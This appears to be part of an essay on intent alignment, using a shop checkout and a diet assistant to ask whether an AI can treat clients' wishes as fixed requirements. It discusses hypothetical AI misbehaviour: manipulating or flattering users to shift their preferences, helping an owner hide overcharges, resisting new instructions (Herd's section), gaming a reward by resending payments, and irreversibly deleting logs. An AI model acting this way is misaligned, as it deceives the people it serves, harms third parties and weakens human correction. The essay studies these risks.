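| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the AI worse than no AI | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

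Alice's case shows the difficulty with the last definition. Each course of action has negative value under one set of preferences, so the assistant may not take either.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that common training methods resemble some of these definitions, though developers usually haven't chosen one. For example, training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers is similar to the final-preferences definition, and could reward flattery. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each definition can go wrong but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes.

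Showing that S and K yield R no longer protects the client if the implementer can alter R. The shop's AI could satisfy an owner who wants fast refunds by speeding them up or by convincing the owner that slow ones are fine, and the owner would end up equally happy either way.

Why someone changes their mind presumably matters more than when. If Alice drops her diet because her doctor says she is well, the assistant should follow her new wish. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate preference changes, which an AI should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It concludes that developers need to understand why people's preferences change. An assistant that applied this distinction would have to judge whether Alice's reasons are good enough, which goes well beyond implementing a requirement.

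Another approach limits influence without judging whether it is good or bad. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring the distance between the preferences a person would develop with the AI and those they would develop under some baseline, such as a human tutor. The total distance over a period must stay within a budget, and no single step may exceed a smaller limit. This could prevent large or sudden shifts, but somebody has to choose the baseline and the budget. A limit that allows enough influence for a school might allow far too much for an election adviser.

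### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether an AI can change people's opinions, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

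| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, had been paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7p per person, and the AI increased them by about 21p.

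The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion depended more on the number of factual claims than on the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. A client who knows less than the AI therefore can't rely on noticing when its arguments are wrong.

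Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among respondents from the policy experiments, who had had their conversations five to ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This suggests that a waiting period before an irreversible decision might protect people, although the study doesn't show how much of the effect disappears within a day or a week.

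The experiments don't show that ordinary assistants change what their users want. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people, using the strategies that had worked best in earlier research, while an owner's assistant has instructions to help. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, mostly about public policy. People may hold firmer views about their own shops, or weaker ones about technical matters they have never considered. The study also did not measure how often an AI would try to persuade people without being asked.

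The effects could also be stronger in ordinary use, because an assistant may talk to the same owner every day for years. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations make the effects last or add up. An assistant can also influence its owner without intending to persuade. An owner who asks which payment company to use will get a long, well-informed answer, and will probably come to care about the features it mentions. A good human consultant has the same effect, but the owner can more easily compare the consultant's advice with what other people say.

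### Does a more capable AI know better what the client wants?

Defenders of intent alignment can answer much of this by pointing out that the abilities that make an AI hard to check also help it understand its client. A more capable AI should notice sooner that Midas will starve, that a payment can go through even when the reply is lost, and that an owner who asks for speed wouldn't accept double charges. It can explain a difficult design in simpler terms or choose one that is easier to check. It could also recognise that its advice is affecting the client, and say so. If it is trying to do what the client wants, and the client doesn't want to be manipulated, it has a reason not to manipulate them.

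This reply works best where the client's wish doesn't depend on what the AI does. The owner wants one charge per order, and would still want it after any honest conversation about payments. That wish is a fact the AI can discover, and a more capable AI is more likely to discover it. Most of the shop's checkout requirements are probably like this.

However, the reply assumes that the AI has the right motive, and greater ability doesn't give it that motive. The client also needs some evidence of the motive, which is harder to get the less the client understands of what the AI does.

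Better guessing can't settle what the client wants when that depends on the AI's own choices. Suppose Alice's assistant can predict perfectly how she will feel. It knows that she will be fairly satisfied if it keeps to healthy food and very satisfied if it reassures her. Both predictions are true, but they don't determine which outcome it should bring about. Carroll and colleagues note that this conflict remains in their own analysis, even though they assume that the AI knows all the preferences a person could have and how they change.

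Alice asked the assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, which told it how to handle a change of mind. Clients could give more instructions like this, such as telling the AI not to try to talk them out of certain goals. But clients may change their minds about these instructions too, and most will never give any. The developer's training then determines how freely the assistant may influence them. People disagree about whether alignment includes protecting a client's values from such influence.

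The assistant could ask Alice which of her preferences should count, and for many decisions that would be enough. An estate agent who correctly predicts that a client will come to love a house still has to let the client decide whether to buy it. But the client can talk to friends and a surveyor first. If nearly everything Alice knows about her diet comes from the assistant, her answer will depend partly on what it has already told her.

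## Can intent alignment treat wishes as requirements to be implemented?

Alice's assistant can change what she wants, so it can't find out her requirement once and then carry it out. The shop owner is an easier client because the wish for one charge per order doesn't depend on what the AI says. Whether intent alignment can treat wishes as requirements depends on how many wishes are like the owner's and what the AI should do about the others.

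### Two ways to divide the problem

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, compared two ways of dividing the problem of building AI that does what we want. One, which Shah calls definition and optimization, is to define the behaviour we want and then work out how to obtain it. This resembles the requirements model because whoever does the optimizing can take the definition as given, just as the turnstile's programmer could with the specification, S.

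The other way, which Shah finds in Christiano's essay, is to make an AI that tries to do what we want and then make it competent enough to succeed. Nobody gives the AI a definition of what the operator wants, and finding that out counts as part of its competence.

Shah prefers to separate motivation from competence, mainly because he thinks it is safer. An AI that is trying to help may make mistakes, but he considers it much less likely to cause a disaster such as human extinction. A slightly wrong definition could be far more dangerous, because a powerful optimizer will pursue whatever the definition rewards, including its errors. Shah also points out that people can already be motivated to help. He can imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour from his goals. A helper can also consult the client during the work, which is harder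 if someone has to finish the definition first.

Shah admits that the idea is informal and that researchers had done little work on it. Many of them would also argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will end up pursuing definite goals, so someone still has to define those goals correctly. Shah doesn't find that argument convincing.

Another objection in the same discussion is that once somebody has written a correct definition, others can plug it into better and better optimizers, but motivation can't be passed on this way. Each way of making an AI try to help may need its own way of making it competent. According to the reply, nobody can formally specify what a solution to the motivation problem must deliver, but motivation and competence are still fairly distinct in concept. In engineering, S made this kind of handover possible. Defenders of intent alignment who follow Christiano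 have given that up, so they can't also claim that the AI is in the programmer's position.

### What does "what H wants" mean?

Christiano admits that his definition leaves the phrase "what H wants" open. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. These differ in the checkout example. The owner's instruction was to send the payment again. The goal was presumably to collect payment for orders that would otherwise go unpaid, and the expected consequence was more completed sales. The outcome the owner would have endorsed was one charge per order.

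The same paper recommends setting the target beforehand instead of reconstructing it from the results. Engineers would agree, since otherwise a client could call any disappointing result a failure to follow instructions. But the owner hadn't thought about lost replies, so the only target that covered them was unstated.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets. The last column of the table applies them to the shop.

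| Target | What the AI does | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the client tells it to do | Send the payment again after a timeout |
| Expressed intentions | What the client means | Rescue orders whose payment failed |
| Revealed preferences | What the client's behaviour shows they prefer | Follow the pattern of the owner's past decisions |
| Informed preferences | What the client would want if rational and informed | Make sure each order incurs one charge |
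| Interests | What is objectively best for the client | Perhaps persuade the owner to change payment companies |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Treat customers fairly, including those who have already paid twice |

Intent alignment clearly includes expressed intentions and, if defined broadly, informed preferences. The checkout case depends on the broader definition, because the owner's expressed intention didn't cover payments that had gone through.

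Gabriel finds a fault in every target for alignment. Instructions lead to the Midas problem, while intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. Better information corrects some of these mistakes, but a well-informed, logical person can still want to hurt someone. Aiming at people's interests would avoid much of this trouble, but stealing may be in a person's interest even when they have no right to do it. He concludes that AI should follow principles based on values, which can leave room for the client's wishes within limits, though someone still has to choose those principles.

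### The dilemma

A designer who wants to leave value judgements to the client can have the AI take wishes as stated, but then the gaps remain and customers pay twice. If the AI interprets the wishes instead, it can fill the gaps, but then the AI, or whoever trained it, has to judge what the client would want. Unlike Byrnes's dilemma about the letter and spirit of rules, this problem arises even if the AI has exactly the right motive.

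Taking wishes as stated isn't a serious option for most work, as the retry module example showed. So a defender of the comparison has to show that interpreting wishes doesn't involve value judgements. The best argument is that what a client would want is a fact, and the AI only has to predict it. On this view, the prediction may take difficult judgements, but they aren't value judgements, just as weather forecasters can predict rain without deciding whether it ought to rain.

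We can test whether a client has a definite wish by imagining how they would answer if the question were described to them in different ways. If they would give the same answer under every fair and accurate description, there is a fact for the AI to predict, and a wrong prediction is an ordinary mistake. If their answer changes with the description, somebody has to choose the description, and the AI can't make that choice by predicting more accurately. Deciding which descriptions are fair also takes some judgement, but often any sensible choice gives the same answer.

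### Three versions of the checkout

The following versions of the checkout story are illustrations, with invented details.

In the original version, the owner clearly wants customers to be charged only once but didn't say so. If asked whether customers should pay twice when a reply goes missing, the owner would say no. An honest owner would still say no after hearing that the fix takes another day's work or that few customers would notice. The AI can predict this answer, and the owner can quickly confirm it. The comparison with engineering works well here because the AI is discovering a requirement the client already has.

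Gabriel argues that even to understand an intention, an AI may need a robust grasp of people's preferences and values. That seems right, but knowing what people value is different from deciding what is valuable. A historian can explain why a remark would have insulted a Roman senator without thinking the senator was right to be insulted. An AI can likewise learn that shopkeepers don't want to charge people twice, even if its designers have no opinion on the matter.

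Now suppose the AI reads the logs and discovers that 149 customers paid twice during the past year. Nine complained, and the owner refunded them. The other 140 overpaid by an average of £45, so the shop still has £6,300 of their money. The owner doesn't know about these overpayments and has no view on refunding past duplicates.

The owner's behaviour doesn't reveal much, because refunding nine people who complained fits both "refund everyone who paid twice" and "refund only people who complain" equally well. Gabriel describes this as a general difficulty with inferring preferences from behaviour, since many sets of preferences would explain the same actions. He also cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people's intentions belong to larger plans that are usually only partly filled in. The owner's plan for the shop has nothing in it about old duplicates.

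The owner's answer might also depend on how the AI raises the subject. If the AI reports that 140 customers have each lost about £45 through the shop's mistake, the owner may tell it to pay them back at once. If it reports that refunds would cost £6,300, about a month's profit, and that nobody else has complained, the owner may prefer to wait. Both descriptions are accurate, so the AI could predict both answers perfectly and still not know which to act on.

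The AI can give the owner both sets of facts and ask what to do, as a decent bookkeeper would. The owner then decides about the refunds, so the designers don't have to settle what the shop owes its customers. But the designers still have to decide whether an AI used to write a retry module should mention old duplicates at all. An AI that delivered a perfect module and said nothing would have met every requirement the owner had, so its silence is a fault only if the customers' losses count too.

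In the last version, the owner knows about the duplicates and wants to hide them from customers. The owner asks the AI to repair the checkout, remove the old duplicates from the order history that customers can see, and avoid the subject when customers write in. The AI knows exactly what the owner wants, and if it tries to do that, as Christiano's definition requires, it will help hide the overcharging.

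Christiano could reply that he never claimed an aligned AI would always behave well. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help designers who hoped to avoid value judgements. In choosing whether the AI helps or refuses, they decide whether the owner's wish counts for more than the customers' money. Hammer makers also let customers decide how to use their product, and few people object, but unlike a hammer, an AI can write a misleading letter to someone who has paid twice.

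*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has mostly focused on a single human operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the goals and well-being of other people. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) holds that judging whether a system is aligned requires specifying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. An engineer would ask much the same questions about a requirement, which the client and the public authorities usually answer.

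If the law forbids hiding the overcharges, designers can treat the law as a requirement from another client, as bridge builders do with safety rules. This covers the worst cases. But if the owner only wants to say nothing and refund anyone who asks, and the law allows it, the designers have no other client's requirement to rely on.

### Can the AI just follow instructions?

Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, tries to avoid the dilemma by asking less of the AI. He thinks developers will probably build the first AGIs to follow instructions, and that this is a better idea than trying to give them human values. Such an AI would learn what people tend to mean by what they say, rather than what its client wants in any deep sense, and would check with the client before doing anything important. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check".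 He doesn't want the AI to be motivated by helpfulness either, because it would then have to interpret what counts as helpful.

His model for an intent-aligned AI is a good employee. If the boss asks the employee to increase sales of one product, they won't do it by taking sales from another, because the boss might not want that. If the boss asks for a European division, the employee discusses possible plans with the boss before committing to one. Even if the employee is sure the boss deep down wants a holiday, they won't arrange a month off without asking, because people dislike having such decisions made for them.

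Herd argues that developers could then launch an AGI without first solving ethics, and people could work out what they want for the far future as they go along. He expects AI to take months or years to progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which would give people time to question the system and rebuild it if they disliked the answers. He would find the plan much less attractive if the change were very fast.

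At the shop, Herd's employee would do well in two of the three cases. They would ask what should happen if the money had already moved, and would probably mention the 140 customers. To do either, an AI would first have to notice that there is something to check, which current agents often fail to do. If the owner wanted the duplicates kept quiet, an AI whose only aim was to follow instructions would comply.

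In a discussion of Herd's proposal, a commenter argues that it doesn't really avoid the problem of values. People want an AI to do what they mean, which depends on what they value, so a perfect instruction-follower would have to understand its client's values completely and act on them. Another commenter adds that there are several ways to understand a person's values, and they can conflict. When someone keeps trying to quit smoking, the mistake could be either the smoking or the attempts to quit, depending on what the person really wants. If this person asks an AI to order "the usual" from the corner shop, the AI has to decide whether to include cigarettes.

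The reply in that discussion is that following instructions tolerates errors better than pursuing values does, because the client can explain further and the AI can ask about cigarettes. This seems right as long as the client is available and the mistake isn't too hard to correct. Following instructions makes the value judgements smaller and returns many of them to the client, but it doesn't remove them.

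*Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) argues that the AI can't limit itself to small judgements. Any instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous, so the AI must either interpret it or ask. If it asks, the answer will also be ambiguous, so it must eventually act on its own interpretation. It also has to settle trade-offs its developers never considered, and refuse requests that would have horrible results by the developers' own standards. An AI that did all this properly would be following its developers' *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought it through. The post's author expects an AI that fell short of this to eventually do something its developers never wanted.

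Herd replied that long-term intent alignment is indeed "pretty much incoherent", because people don't have many long-term intentions. He uses "intent alignment" to mean following a particular person's short-term instructions as that person meant them. The post's author, unsatisfied, asked what such an AI would do if a disgruntled programmer took over the channel that gives it instructions. To ignore the programmer, the AI would need another source of information about what the real developers want.

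The argument about ambiguity proves less than it seems to. Instructions between people are never perfectly clear either, yet a builder can usually start work on a kitchen after asking two questions. After the owner confirms that customers should pay once, any remaining ambiguity doesn't affect the next month's orders. The argument is stronger for an AI that works for years with little supervision, because small differences in interpretation can add up over that time.

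### Herd's second thoughts

About a year after his first post, Herd (2025) described four problems with the approach in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. He considered it harder than he had thought, but even more likely to be tried.

An AI trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist the next one, because a new instruction would stop it from finishing. Herd suggests making the AI's first priority shutting down when told to, its second staying open to further instructions, and its third carrying out the latest instruction. He admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack". Another problem is establishing who may give instructions, especially as users still trick language models into breaking their rules. People can also give foolish or malicious instructions, which becomes more dangerous as more people control powerful systems.

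Developers train AI not only to follow instructions but also to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. Herd raises concerns about how these aims will combine in an AI that remembers its conclusions and can rethink its goals. Training an AI to refuse already involves a value judgement, because somebody at the company has to decide which requests are harmful. These may include the owner's request to hide the duplicates. So developers don't leave all questions of value to the client, and few people would want them to.

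A commenter on the post expects refusals alone to become inadequate, because more capable AI will receive more varied requests that could harm other people. The AI would need human values as well as instructions to weigh the consequences for those people. Herd accepts that developers may try a mixture, but thinks they will want instructions to dominate so that they can still correct the system. He would probably choose instructions over values for the first AGI, though he objects that nobody should be building one yet. He hopes that such an AI could then help people solve the problem of values. On this view, treating wishes as instructions is temporary and postpones the moral questions.

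### What counts as competence?

Wei Dai, who also commented on Christiano's essay, was uneasy about leaving so many problems to competence. These include helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Dai considers both problems crucial and urgent, and he objected that the division makes them look less important.

Christiano partly conceded the point. He wrote that it was bad to use a definition to decide which research matters most, and that he shouldn't have called the excluded problems "much less urgent". But he still thought they were different problems, which people should discuss and try to solve separately.

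His reasons for working on alignment first rested on rough estimates. He put the chance that AI would become clearly superhuman within 20 "subjective years" at more than a third, and guessed that in those cases misalignment would destroy about 20% of the value of the future. That gives an annual loss of about

(1/3 × 20%) / 20 ≈ 0.3%

Christiano guessed that trying to influence how society's values change would be perhaps ten times less cost-effective. He stressed that this ranking depended on the numbers and that he knew of no simple argument for it, so someone with different guesses could reasonably reverse it.

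Shah defended the division differently, arguing that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai answered that helping is much harder than realising one should help, and that what counts as irreversible or high-impact depends on what one values. Suppose the shop's AI deletes last year's payment logs to save space. This is harmless if nobody cares about old duplicates, but irreversible if the owner would have wanted to refund the 140 customers, because the shop can no longer find out who they were.

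The word "competence" also suggests that a more skilled AI could find a right answer. There is one for the lost replies, but not for the refunds if the owner's view of them depends on how the AI describes them. In that case, calling the refunds a competence problem makes a value judgement look like a technical one.

Dai also questioned whether a person's own preferences should be final. Christiano had described the problem in terms of how society's values change and what people prefer about those changes. Dai compared this to saying that mathematicians have preferences about how their beliefs change. Many mathematicians would object that they want their beliefs to be true. If there are also truths about what people should value, an AI that only follows its client's preferences may help the client make a mistake. So designers who treat the client's wish as final seem to have taken a side in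 a philosophical dispute.

They can avoid taking sides by saying that the client has the authority to decide, which doesn't imply that the client is right. People may spend their money foolishly, and a bank that carries out their instructions isn't endorsing their choices. But this authority usually covers only a person's own affairs, such as the layout of the checkout page, and not other people's £6,300.

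### Contracts and judges

Contracting is another possible model for work done on someone else's behalf. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's instructions to a contract. In theory, a contract could state what should happen in every possible situation, and it would then work like a perfect specification. In practice, contracts have gaps. Even a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People can't foresee everything, writing more terms takes time and money, and courts can't check some facts. The parties may also leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate when they know more.

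Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and then meets a vase on its usual path. If its reward depends only on the boxes, the robot will ignore the vase. But a human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract. Movers who break things may have to pay for the damage, lose work, or feel ashamed.

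On this model, the answer to a question the instructions leave open can come from outside the relationship. If the law requires a shop to return money it took by mistake, the AI doesn't have to guess how the owner would feel about the 140 customers, and the owner's wish to hide the duplicates doesn't automatically become a term of the agreement. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a similar approach in the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. When instructions are incomplete, agency law applies rules about what authority they reasonably imply. It also requires loyalty to the client. Loyalty alone might favour keeping quiet about the duplicates, but the paper recommends that developers combine it with honesty and avoiding harm.

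Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider building a fixed set of norms into the AI as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, nobody may care about the vase, but those people may care very much if it is sacred to them. The AI would have to find out which norms apply where it is working, as a human mover does. Language models have learned a great deal about such norms from text, so this is probably easier now than in 2018. But an online shop may have customers in twenty countries with different customs, and someone must still decide whose customs apply.

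The economics of contracts also explains a danger in how developers reward AI. If a school pays its teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. So it can be better to pay a smaller bonus for the measurable part of a job, or none. If a developer rewarded the shop's agent for the proportion of timed-out orders that end up paid, the agent could score very well by sending every payment again.

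Human movers also have a reason to respect implied terms, because they want to keep their jobs and reputations. An AI that knows the norms perfectly may have no such reason, so its training has to make it care about the norms. The contract model therefore needs the right motive as much as intent alignment does, though that motive would include respecting other people's norms as well as the client's wishes.

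*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI to a judge. In Caputo's simplified account, a judge begins with statutes and constitutional rules, then looks at earlier cases and tries to extend their pattern to the new one. When several outcomes fit the earlier cases equally well, the judge chooses between them by considering justice, equity, policy or principle, and gives reasons that will guide later judges. Caputo sees a similar structure in AI, where training data play the part of earlier cases and alignment is supposed to guide the choice when several responses are plausible.

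This model makes explicit that interpretation can require value judgements. Existing practice settles the case of the lost replies, since no ordinary shop means to charge twice. It may not settle whether a shop should search its records for people who overpaid without noticing, so a judge would have to weigh the customers' claim against the cost to the shop. The judge would also have to explain the decision, and the losing side could usually appeal. An AI that chose without telling the owner would provide neither protection, but one that reported its choice and reasons would provide something similar.

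The judge model fits less well in other respects. Judges get their authority from the public and are supposed to be neutral between the parties, whereas the owner wanted an assistant who would take the shop's side within reason. Courts must also follow certain earlier decisions, while training data only make some responses more likely. The model is a poor fit for routine work such as designing a checkout page. It is most useful in the uncommon cases where the client's wishes don't cover the situation or conflict with other people's claims.

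### Can designers leave the values until later?

Gabriel uses the term "simple thesis" for a broader version of the hope behind the requirements model. The thesis is that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people load whatever values they like afterwards.

Gabriel doubts that the thesis is entirely true, because the methods used to build an AI may affect which values it can have. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward. This suits moral theories such as utilitarianism, in which people should produce as much good as possible. Gabriel suspects it is harder to make such a system respect rights, which forbid certain actions even when they would do more good overall. He presented this as a possibility in 2020. Today's assistants also learn from huge amounts of text, and people can give them rules in ordinary language, so the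 difficulty may be smaller than he feared.

Gabriel's other argument applies whatever the technology. If designers had an AI learn values from people's behaviour, they would still be making value choices, because they would have to decide whose behaviour to include and whether to leave out people who behave badly. He concludes that designers can't work out what an AI ought to do from facts about what people do alone.

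Intent alignment can still treat a wish as a requirement when the client already has the wish, would express it under any fair wording of the question, and is entitled to decide the matter. Many wishes meet these conditions, including the wish to charge only once per order and wishes about most of the technical details of a checkout. Designers can leave these matters to the client, and mistakes about them are failures of knowledge or skill.

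When one of the conditions fails, the designers' choices about training and defaults affect the result, whether or not they think of these as moral choices. Designers can make these choices without a complete moral theory. According to Gabriel, the main task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. "Tell the owner if the shop seems to have other people's money" is a value judgement, but utilitarians, lawyers and most shopkeepers could probably agree on it. They might find it harder to agree on whether the AI should tell the customers if the owner won't.
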